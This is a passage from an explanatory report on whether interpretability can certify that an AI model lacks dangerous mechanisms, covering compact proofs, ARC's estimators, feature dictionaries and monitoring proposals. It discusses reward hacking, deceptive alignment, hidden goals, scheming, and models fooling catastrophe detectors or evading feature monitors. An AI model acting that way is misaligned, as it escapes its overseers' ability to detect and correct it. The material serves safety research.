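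Debugging is a harder test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the reward model, the program that scores responses during training, and to hide this. AI agents then investigated it with different sets of tools. Agents with the autoencoder could find the hidden motive without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed, but they didn't find significantly more odd behaviours. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained documents describing the errors, the autoencoder provided no benefit. The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. Because the investigators were all AI agents, the experiment didn't measure what people would understand.

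An experiment on absence claims would also need models that lack the mechanism in question. Suppose researchers gave reviewers 20 adders with an override and 20 without, in random order. If the reviewers cleared 19 of the adders without an override and two of those with one, they would be 9.5 times as likely to clear an adder without an override as one with it. Repeating the experiment without giving reviewers the explanation would show how much it had contributed to that ratio.

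## Can an explanation be turned into a proof about the model?

Researchers can use an explanation in a calculation that gives a guarantee about the network, rather than asking people to judge the explanation. A poor explanation then produces a weak guarantee, however convincing it sounds. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

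### How a compact proof works

A compact proof needs a verifier. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, this is a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works. It returns a number, b, and the researchers prove mathematically that b can never exceed the network's true average score:

average of f over the input distribution ≥ b

Here f scores the network's answer to one input. In these experiments f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a lower bound on accuracy.

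The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the verifier uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained components to the values that would reduce the model's performance most.

They judge a proof by its tightness, which is the accuracy it guarantees, b, divided by the true accuracy, and by its length, which is roughly the amount of computation the verifier needs. An empty proof requires no computation but guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%. A brute-force proof runs the network on every input and gives the exact accuracy, but this takes too much computation to be feasible for a large network. A good explanation should allow a proof that guarantees close to the true accuracy with far less computation than brute force.

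### Finding the largest of four numbers

The main experiment used transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head, no MLP blocks and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random seeds, and on average they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Inputs of four numbers were the longest for which a brute-force proof was feasible.

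The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers and the direct route from the last number to the output hardly matter.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this explanation to different degrees. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

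| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also treats all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplifies the attention scores and the direct route | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the leftover error | 2²² | 0.0003% |

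The second proof relies on attention outputting a weighted average of what it copies from each position. A mixture of smaller numbers therefore can't pull the answer further off than the worst of them could alone. For the input 10, 50, 20, 30, the verifier checks simpler sequences such as 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30, which keep the same largest and last numbers. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. This proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

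The shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Since the network barely attends to numbers well below the largest, the verifier can group them and assume the worst case for each group. It also finds the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which saves time but can combine situations that never occur together. Suppose that a certain number adds 10 to the right answer's lead through one route and takes away 10 through another, while all other numbers have no effect through either route. The combined effect is always 0, but the separate worst cases are 0 and −10, so the verifier has to allow for −10. The correction for shared inputs moves most of the effect that depends on the shared number into a single calculation. It raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

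The results support using the bound to grade explanations. When proofs replaced the attention scores with a simpler pattern, networks that fitted the pattern more closely tended to receive higher bounds, although the relationship was loose. Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the networks, and that they couldn't find a much shorter proof for the copying step.

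### Small errors that add up

Shortening the proofs further exposed a more general problem. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a very simple matrix closely approximates the product. But multiplying the matrices takes a lot of compute, so Gross and colleagues tried approximating each matrix separately, which left a small error in each. They had no explanation of how these errors combined, so the verifier had to allow for the worst combination. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless.

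For example, if a hundred components each contribute an error of 0.01 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. In the worst case, they all point the same way and the total is 1. A network whose right answer leads by 0.5 would be reliable in practice, but the verifier couldn't certify it because it has to allow for the worst case.

Better interpretability may not solve this problem. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, even in networks with random weights. If so, researchers could understand everything systematic about a large model and still be unable to write a compact proof of its behaviour.

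### Later proofs

Gross and colleagues repeated their experiment on 604 more networks with different numbers of inputs. Gross and other researchers have since worked on a compact proof for small networks that combine permutations, the task on which two earlier explanations had contradicted each other. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies proof to circuits instead of whole-network accuracy. Its automated search finds circuits in vision models with guarantees that hold throughout a continuous region of inputs, including inputs nobody has tried. An ordinary faithfulness score can't cover untried inputs, but these guarantees don't extend outside the region. None of this work comes close to a guarantee about the general behaviour of a large language model.

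### A certificate for the adder

A sound proof certifies only true statements, so it can't certify 100% accuracy for the original adder, which is right on 99 of its 100 inputs. If the explanation covers only the sum and carry components, the verifier has to allow for the override being active on every pair, and the bound b is 0%. To raise it, the examiner must work out from the weights when the override can be active. Suppose a rough analysis shows that it can be active only when the first digit is 7 and the second is between 1 and 5. This rules out the override on the other 95 pairs and raises the bound to 95%. A full analysis raises it to 99%.

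The certificate for 95% allows up to five wrong answers but doesn't identify them. Someone who saw only the percentage couldn't tell whether the network fails on 7 and 3, on five other pairs or on none. The verifier's working is more useful, because a case-by-case proof produces a list of the cases left unproven. Here the list would contain five pairs, and the examiner could test the network on all of them. A safety reviewer should ask for that list as well as the bound.

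When N inputs are equally likely, a proven lower bound of b on accuracy allows up to (1 − b) × N failures. The 95.31% guarantee for the largest-number networks allows about 787,000 wrong answers. To rule out every failure, the bound has to exceed 1 − 1/N, which for a pair of ten-digit numbers means certifying accuracy above 1 − 10⁻²⁰. A developer who wants to show that a dangerous output never occurs therefore needs to prove a statement about every input rather than a high average.

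A short proof can also include useful information that a long one omits. Brute force certifies the corrected adder at 100% without identifying the override or the corrector that cancels it. A verifier that handles these two components separately certifies only 99%, because it has to allow for the override acting alone on 7 and 3. It can reach 100% only if the explanation shows that the two always cancel, and a reviewer who read that explanation would learn that deleting the corrector restores the error.

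### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, has made such estimates its main research goal. An estimate can be wrong, but unlike a worst-case guarantee, it doesn't have to assume that all the small errors are in the same direction.

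The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the aim with a catastrophe detector, a second program that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. The developer wants to know the probability that an output will be labeled catastrophic, and to train the model until that probability is very low. Running the model on random inputs is impractical if the probability is tiny, because even showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a catastrophic output.

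Knowing a model's structure can make the probability of a rare failure much easier to estimate. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. Multiplying gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ that all three hold. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, while observing the combined event would take around 10¹⁸.

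The estimate in this example depends on the conditions being independent. If one secret phrase in the prompt triggered all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC replies that such dependence must itself have a structural cause, which a good enough explanation would include, but someone still has to find that explanation.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about a network's structure, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose we estimate from a rough argument that a function's outputs average 0, then compute 100 of its 2ⁿ outputs and get 1 each time. If we relied on sampling, we would now estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, unless we had a structural reason to expect the same result elsewhere. This caution is useful for safety because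 a model may behave well on every tested input for reasons that don't apply to other inputs.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. With enough time for N runs of the network, sampling has an average squared error of

variance of the output / N

Under the principle, some mechanistic estimator achieves at least this accuracy in about the same time when given a suitable explanation that is about as long as the network or shorter. An explanation could meet this standard by stating the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, with too many answers for a short explanation to list. The explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network, since only the estimator has to use it.

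The ten-digit adder shows how much such an estimator could help. Suppose someone has found an override that responds to one particular pair of ten-digit numbers. Each of the twenty digits has a one-in-ten chance of matching, so the estimator can calculate a failure rate of 10⁻²⁰ from the structure without running the adder.

### Results on random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with networks that have never had any training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, considered networks of fully connected layers with random weights. They wanted the average output when the inputs follow a standard bell curve. Their algorithm describes the numbers in each layer by their cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means, variances and covariances and goes on to measure departures from a bell curve.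 It has three steps:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs, which the bell curve determines.
2. Use the weights to calculate how each layer changes the cumulants, keeping only those up to a chosen order.
3. Read off the mean of the output.

The method runs no inputs through the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high accuracy, the best version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

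The method's advantage was especially large for rare events. If an event has a small probability p, always guessing zero gives a squared error of p², while sampling N times gives about p/N, so sampling is worse than guessing zero whenever p is below 1/N. The researchers used the method to estimate how often an output value would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities around one in 570,000, a hundred times below what that many samples could usefully measure, the method's typical error was less than 30%. It still beat the alternatives until the probabilities were almost another hundred times smaller.

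These errors are averages over many random networks. A safety reviewer needs an estimate for one trained network, and training may have given that network the kind of structure that the algorithm ignores. An override, for example, depends on a precise arrangement of weights that would hardly ever arise by chance.

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC's estimators for some other random problems, such as how often a random logical formula is true. These problems also have no learned parameters. ARC and the contest company AIcrowd have since launched a competition for better estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd describes random networks as the base case and trained ones as "remarkably hard".

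A stronger version of ARC's conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by at least a small margin, has already failed. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a key part of it, which they verified in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and they consider it only a small setback for ARC's wider programme. But "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, and they had hoped that beating sampling could serve as a formal substitute. Without a definition or a substitute, a computer can measure an estimator's accuracy but can't check that the estimator works from the network's structure.

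### The gap between random and trained networks

Progress on trained networks is much more limited. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters and failed. Hilton writes that merely matching sampling on that network would be a major breakthrough.

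Gross and colleagues could prove something useful about networks with 8,320 weights because their standard was lower than ARC's. A bound of 95% can leave much of a network unexplained, whereas ARC counts a network as fully understood only if its accuracy, given the explanation, is no more surprising than the amount of selection during training would lead one to expect. The tasks and architectures also differ, so neither parameter count marks a general limit. But no result on either standard suggests that researchers could soon apply these methods to current language models, which have billions of parameters or more.

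Paul Christiano, in *returning to arc* (2026), describes ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for a network is not much harder than training it, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He writes that running a language model is currently the only way to find out how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem.

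It may also not always be possible to find the explanation in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concludes that if a model's weights could hide a mechanism in this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes recording structure as training creates it. An outside reviewer who receives only the finished weights couldn't do this, so a safety case that relied on the method would also need trustworthy records of training.

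### What would the theorem say?

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier needs a precise statement to prove. Gross and colleagues note that their method covers any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. Accuracy at finding the largest number qualifies because a short program can check each answer. Deception still lacks a formal specification, since it depends on more than the words of the output and nobody has written a function that identifies it reliably.

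A catastrophe detector could stand in for the missing definition, but a guarantee would then apply to the detector's labels. Suppose the detector misses a fraction m of catastrophic outputs. Then

true catastrophe rate ≤ labelled catastrophe rate / (1 − m)

If a proof limits the labelled rate to one in a billion and the detector misses half of all catastrophes, the true rate is at most one in 500 million. But if the detector misses all but one in a million, the true rate could be as high as one in a thousand. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could fool it. Training the model to avoid the label could increase the share of catastrophes the detector misses, even if the proved limit on the labelled rate stayed the same.

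ARC hopes eventually to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, by checking whether the usual mechanism produced it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives a personal view, says that nobody has stated this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. It also describes the question of what behaviour to reward as the most neglected part of ARC's programme.

A proof also needs a formal description of the inputs. A compact proof averages over a stated distribution, such as all sequences of four numbers with equal weight, but no formula describes what people will type into a chatbot. ARC proposes learning the input distribution from examples and reserving mechanistic analysis for the model, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its examiners, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. This is plausible for ordinary requests,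 but attackers choose their prompts to cause failures, and past examples may be a poor guide to what they will try next.

Some narrower safety properties are easier to state. A developer could define a violation as any output in which an agent issues a file-deletion command when its instructions contain no confirmation code. A program can check each output for this violation, so a verifier could in principle prove that the agent never commits it. The proof would not rule out the agent destroying the same files by overwriting them, unless the definition included overwriting.

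## How much must be explained before something can be declared absent?

An explanation of one mechanism implies nothing about the rest of the network. Someone can know exactly how the adder gets from two digits to a sum and then to an answer without knowing whether it has any overrides, or how many. A claim of absence therefore needs a further premise. The examiner can argue either that a list of the network's mechanisms is complete and nothing on it is dangerous, or that some constraint rules the behaviour out whatever mechanisms the network contains.

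### Listing every feature

In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah writes that safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim must hold for every input, even those unlike any in training, whereas machine learning normally deals with average results over a distribution of inputs. Olah suggests that if researchers had a complete set of a model's features, they could check all of them, an approach known as enumerative safety.

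*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) points out that a model has to represent bad behaviour in order to represent the world. Without some representation of lying, for instance, it could hardly follow a spy novel. Showing that a model has no feature for deception would therefore be the wrong goal. The paper suggests a subtler claim, that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. An examiner might choose the circuits that determine what the model tells its users. Checking this requires a map of the connections as well as a list of features.

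Listing works well on the adder. Anyone who reads its weights will find the sum, the carry and the override without entering 7 and 3. The method also distinguishes the corrected adder, which has four components, from the plain adder, which has two.

Language models are harder because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, so any further features have to overlap. The overlap does little harm if the features are rarely active together. But it prevents researchers from listing the features by listing the neurons, a method that nearly works in the early layers of InceptionV1. They don't know how many features there are, so they can't tell when a list is complete.

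Researchers estimate a model's features from its activations, using sparse autoencoders or transcoders, and call the list a dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test where much of the correct list was known in advance. Karvonen and colleagues took a transformer trained on records of chess games and checked how well single dictionary features detected facts about the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the model did encode the facts. On another measure, which let several features represent one fact, the dictionaries scored 0.85 and the probes again scored 0.98.

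Two known faults help to explain how a dictionary can miss something that the model represents:

- In splitting, several features share one concept. A dictionary for GPT-2 small spread a simple fact about the position of names over at least ten features. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, so someone reading through the list would probably not have recognised any of them.
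- In absorption, a more specific feature takes over part of a general one's job. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for words beginning with S did not respond to "short", because a separate feature for that word had replaced it. A feature for deception could likewise stay silent during one particular kind of deception.

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether listing features is a good strategy. If features don't account for everything a network does, even a complete list of them would leave out some of its mechanisms.

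### How much do dictionaries leave out?

A dictionary never reproduces a model's activations exactly. Researchers call the difference the residual, or sometimes dark matter, and measure it in several ways. The table combines figures that Shi and colleagues collected with some that Ameisen, Lindsey, Fraser-Taliente and their colleagues reported.

| Model and method | What researchers measured | Left unexplained |
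|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, one middle layer | Variance of the activations | Up to 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B, one layer, a million features | Variance of the activations | About 22% (from a fitted curve) |
| Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026) | Variance of the activations | 20–40% |
| 18-layer model, 10 million features | Error in reproducing the MLP outputs | About 11.5% |
| The same model and features | Influence on the output that passes through error nodes | 39% |
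| Claude 3.5 Haiku, attribution graphs | Prompts where the graph gave no satisfying insight | About 75% |

The two figures for the 18-layer model differ so much because a path from input to output counts as unexplained if it meets an error node at any point. An 11.5% reconstruction error can therefore affect a much larger share of the computation. A safety case that reports a residual has to state which of these quantities the residual is.

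Larger dictionaries leave less out, but with diminishing returns. For Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted this curve, where d is the number of features:

share of variance left ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

The fitted curve gives 31% for 16,000 features, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. It never drops below 18.6%, but that floor is extrapolated beyond the dictionaries anyone has measured, and a different method might do better.

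The residual contains structure as well as noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of it. Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, which suggests that they miss the same things. Training on narrower text helps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained on clinical text left a smaller residual on such text, although what remained was harder to predict linearly. An examiner could likewise train a dictionary on text about weapons, but this only improves coverage of dangers the examiner has thought of.

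A small residual also doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the right features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Two common types of dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the features. When some features were much more frequent than others, these dictionaries recovered 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent. Other designs did better, recovering up to 43% in the second setting, so the figures depend heavily on the method. But in both settings, variance explained was a poor guide to how many features a dictionary had found.

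### Features too rare to sample

A dictionary learned from activations can include a feature only if the feature was active somewhere in the training sample. Suppose a feature is active on average once per billion tokens (word-pieces), and researchers draw N tokens independently at random. The probability that they never see it active is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^N ≈ e^(−N/10⁹)

If a feature occurs on average once per billion tokens, a sample of a billion tokens has a chance of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of missing it, the same as the chance of missing the adder's exception in 100 random trials. Two of the studies that Shi and colleagues cite trained each dictionary on 500 million tokens, which would miss the feature 61% of the time. A 95% chance of including it at least once takes about three billion tokens. One occurrence is unlikely to be enough to learn a feature from, and a thousand occurrences would take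 about a trillion tokens.

These figures are optimistic because real samples consist of whole documents, and a feature tends to be active many times in the same document. If it is active 100 times in each document where it appears, those documents occur only once per 100 billion tokens. A sample of a billion tokens then misses the feature 99% of the time.

Enumerative safety also requires finding every rare feature. If a model had 1,000 features that were each active on one in a billion tokens, about 368 of them would never be active in a sample of a billion independently drawn tokens.

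Elhage and colleagues expect rare features because language models know about people with only modest public profiles, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up much less than once in a million tokens. A feature that is rare in a sample may still matter in use. If a model processed a trillion tokens a day, a feature active on one token in a billion would occur about a thousand times a day, and an attacker who knew what triggered it could activate it at will.

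### Why a small residual can matter

The adder shows that a dangerous mechanism may take up very little of a network's activity. Suppose the override component is 1 when the inputs are 7 and 3, and 0 for every other pair. Over the hundred input pairs, the sum component has a variance of 16.5, the carry 0.2475 and the override 0.0099. An explanation that covers only the sum and the carry therefore accounts for 99.94% of the variance.

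A small part of a language model's representation can affect its output much more than the rest does. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues divided a model's representation of a concept into two parts. The smaller part, built from directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, typically held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this part for the corresponding part of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. The result comes from a proprietary model, and nobody has yet replicated it. Conversely, Braun and colleagues found a dictionary that used 593 features to represent a direction with almost no effect on behaviour.

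A dangerous mechanism may also consist of parts that are harmless alone. Suppose one component in the adder detects a 7 in the first position, another detects a 3 in the second, and the answer goes wrong only when both are active. Each is active for ten of the hundred digit pairs and changes nothing by itself, so an examiner checking one component at a time would pass both. Checking components in pairs would catch this case, but a dictionary of 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 discussion between the safety researchers Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, one participant worried that even if researchers fully explained a model by rewriting it as a huge program with understandable variables, unforeseen interactions might still amount to scheming unless the program was very cleanly organised.

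Mechanisms that training or a person has hidden may also resist inspection.

Running only the explained part of the model would remove whatever was in the residual, but at present this degrades performance too much. It also wouldn't remove dangerous interactions among the explained features, or a feature whose label is wrong.

### Ruling a behaviour out

A constraint can exclude mechanisms that nobody has listed. If every route to an adder's output passes through the sum, no mechanism in the adder can give different answers to two pairs with the same sum. The constraint also greatly reduces the number of tests needed. For single-digit numbers, 19 tests, one for each possible sum, check all hundred pairs. For ten-digit numbers, about 20 billion tests would cover all 10²⁰ pairs.

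For language models, the most discussed constraint is limited serial computation. A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, so it can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps before it writes the next token. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can perform one step, and a plan takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. In a standard transformer, the last layer's results can get back to the first layer only through the text the model writes, so the model would have to pass results through its text at least nine times to finish the plan. This is why Smith and colleagues thought that someone reading a model's reasoning had a good chance of seeing a complicated deceptive plan.

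The argument has several limits. A task may need fewer consecutive steps than it seems to. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds. To rule out a behaviour, a developer would have to prove that no such shortcut exists, which is usually very hard. Anyone reading the model's text also has to understand what the model is using it for. The constraint doesn't apply to simple behaviour, such as deleting a file when a certain word appears, or to models that can feed activations back into earlier layers without writing anything.

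A network's size also limits what it can compute. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit about certain families of yes-or-no tasks. To be able to compute every task in such a family, a network of fixed depth needs more neurons per layer than it would need just to store the answers. A bound like this could show that a network is too narrow to perform the whole family of tasks, but not that it can't perform one dangerous task from that family.

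Researchers could also look for constraints that training has produced. A commenter on the 2023 discussion recommended searching for a small set of variables that almost completely determines how some part of the network behaves. Everything else could then affect that part only through those variables, which would rule out many interactions before anyone had explained the mechanism. The commenter thought this would require about 99% precision, or many more nines in some cases. In the adder, the sum determines the answer for 99 of the 100 pairs, and the override is the one exception. A constraint that follows from the wiring holds for all inputs, but one that researchers have only measured may fail on inputs they didn't try.

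### What would be enough?

Olah's standard is a complete set of features and some way to cope with its size. He hopes features fall into families, such as detectors for a given word in a given language, so that people can study the families instead of millions of individual features. He calls the plan vague and highly speculative, and thinks there is a significant chance it won't work.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares it to using a proper debugger on a faulty program instead of printing a few values and guessing. He has no watertight definition of full understanding, but proposes to measure progress with increasingly strict tests. One replaces a model's activations with values simulated from the explanations, and another is causal scrubbing. In both, the model should perform as well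 as before. He writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker tests.

Gao does see progress. The indirect object circuit has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. In the weight-sparse models he and his colleagues trained, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. These circuits also keep working when they replace all other activations with their averages over general text, a harder test than averaging over the task's own prompts.

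Passing Gao's tests would be impressive, but they measure whether the model still performs well, so they could miss the adder's override, because the adder performs better without it. A commenter on his essay makes the related objection that answering a question about a model with certainty also requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere would change the answer, which takes knowledge of the whole model.

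In the 2023 discussion, Greenblatt suggested that researchers would need to explain about 99% of a large model's performance at predicting text, measured from a very simple baseline. Much of that performance comes from abilities that weak models also have, such as basic grammar. By his rough calculation, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would do no better than GPT-3.5, so one that recovered 90% might cover only abilities that raise no safety concerns. Nanda replied that GPT-4's advantage was probably concentrated in a few places, which researchers could study directly, but he thought that enumerative safety would need something like 99.9%.

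The best example Nanda could offer at the time was an account of one attention head in GPT-2 small. It explained 77% of the head's effect, or 30–40% in a more specific version. Even 99.9% would not be enough by itself, since the explanation that omits the adder's override accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance.

By 2025 Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had become more pessimistic. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him that year, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Part of Nanda's argument is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers can test a particular hypothesis about how a model deceives people, but if they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model lacks such a mechanism or they missed it. Nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be confident. Nanda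 guesses that important abilities like deception belong to the cleaner, more understandable part of a model, but he isn't sure. He thinks behavioural tests have equally serious problems, and recommends using both interpretability and behavioural tests as layers in a wider set of defences.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly trying to reduce their reconstruction error. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that, looking back, the team couldn't say what a lower but non-zero error meant or how low it had to be. The team now chooses a safety goal, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries simple methods before complicated ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) discusses the hope of reverse-engineering a whole model to be sure that it contains no deception, and calls this a narrow idea of how the field can help.

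On the pragmatic view, a method is good enough if it beats simpler alternatives at a task that matters. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others who don't know the goal try to discover it. This could support an absence claim with an estimate of how often a search succeeds when there is something to find, which residuals can't provide.

However, the estimate may not carry over to real models. As one participant in the 2023 discussion explained, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose naturally if the people planting it are limited to simple training methods. If they can use any method, they can design the model to defeat the search, which may make the goal harder to find than a natural one. A 90% success rate in the experiment could therefore be too high or too low for the model under review.

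Another view in that discussion was that there need not be a threshold at all, because evidence of absence only has to shift probabilities. Let c be the chance that a search finds a dangerous mechanism if there is one, and f the chance of a false alarm if there isn't. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety after a search that finds nothing is

(1 − f) / (1 − c)

The table assumes no false alarms and an initial probability of 10% that the model contains such a mechanism.

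| Chance of finding a mechanism (c) | Likelihood ratio | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.11% |

One participant doubted that interpretability would ever justify more than a tenfold update against deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Even a tenfold update requires a search that would find the responsible mechanism 90% of the time if it were present. That update would lower a 10% prior probability to about 1.1%. Whether 1.1% is acceptable depends on how much harm the mechanism could do and what other safeguards there are.

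This is the most useful of the standards for a safety case because it allows incomplete explanations to count as evidence. But researchers can easily mistake the share of a model they have explained for c. A dictionary that explains 65% of the variance gives a c of 65% only if a dangerous mechanism is equally likely to be in any part of the variance and the examiner would recognise it. If Nanda's guess about deception is right, c could be higher. For a mechanism that was never active in the dictionary's training sample, c is close to zero, so finding nothing barely changes the probability that the mechanism is present. A developer who reports finding nothing should therefore estimate c separately for common mechanisms, rare ones and combinations of harmless parts.

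## How is evidence from inside models used in safety assessments today?

Nobody can yet fully explain a large model's mechanisms, so safety assessments can use only partial evidence from inside the model. Anthropic has published several assessments that use such evidence. An early proposal gave interpretability a much larger role than it has in the published reports.

### A proposal from 2024

In 2024 Roger Grosse wrote a post for Anthropic about how the company might justify deploying a model capable of serious sabotage. One of the arguments he sketched relied on interpretability. He didn't present it as company policy, and he wrote that it didn't fully address the risk.

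The argument starts with a dictionary of the model's features. The developers pick out features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, which should hardly ever be active during legitimate work. They monitor these features in all use of the model, inside and outside the company. If the features are active more than a handful of times, the company withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. Features of medium concern, such as deception, are a problem only in some contexts, because a model has to represent deception to play a dishonest car salesman in a story, for example.

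The withdrawal rule is unusually definite, but it leaves very little room for false alarms. Suppose a model processes a trillion tokens a day and "a handful" means five activations in a month. A harmless model would stay in service only if the monitor raised at most one false alarm per six trillion tokens.

Grosse also wanted to know whether a model behaved well only because it believed it was being tested. Developers could strengthen or weaken the features that represent this belief and see whether the behaviour changed. To validate the whole procedure, one team would train a model organism, meaning a deliberately misaligned model, to misbehave in a particular situation but still pass all the checks. A second team would try to catch it.

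Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find the features of high concern, since a dictionary misses features that are absent from its training sample and these are almost never active in ordinary use. He considered several ways around the problem:

- Learn the features from the model as it was before safety training.
- Learn them from transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model didn't write itself.
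- Prompt the model to misbehave, although a model fit for release should refuse to do anything catastrophic.
- Disturb the model's activations until it misbehaves.

Each of these depends on the feature also being active when the model misbehaves without such help. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could probably gather enough evidence to show that this is likely, but not enough to be highly confident of it.

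The adder has the same problem. Suppose an examiner who doesn't know about the override for 7 and 3 trains a copy of the network to give a wrong answer for 2 and 9, then finds the component responsible. Monitoring that component in the original network will detect the override for 7 and 3 only if training happened to put both exceptions in the same component.

Someone who had worked on the sketch replied that finding these features was an open problem and might be impossible. A rule about combinations of features might work better than one about single features. For instance, the monitor could raise an alarm if a feature for harmful intent was active but features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character were not.

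Another commenter suggested testing whether a model could evade the monitor. Anthropic had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, so researchers could ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping that feature as inactive as possible. If more capable models did this better, a monitor that worked on today's model might fail on the next one.

### Searching a model for a planted objective

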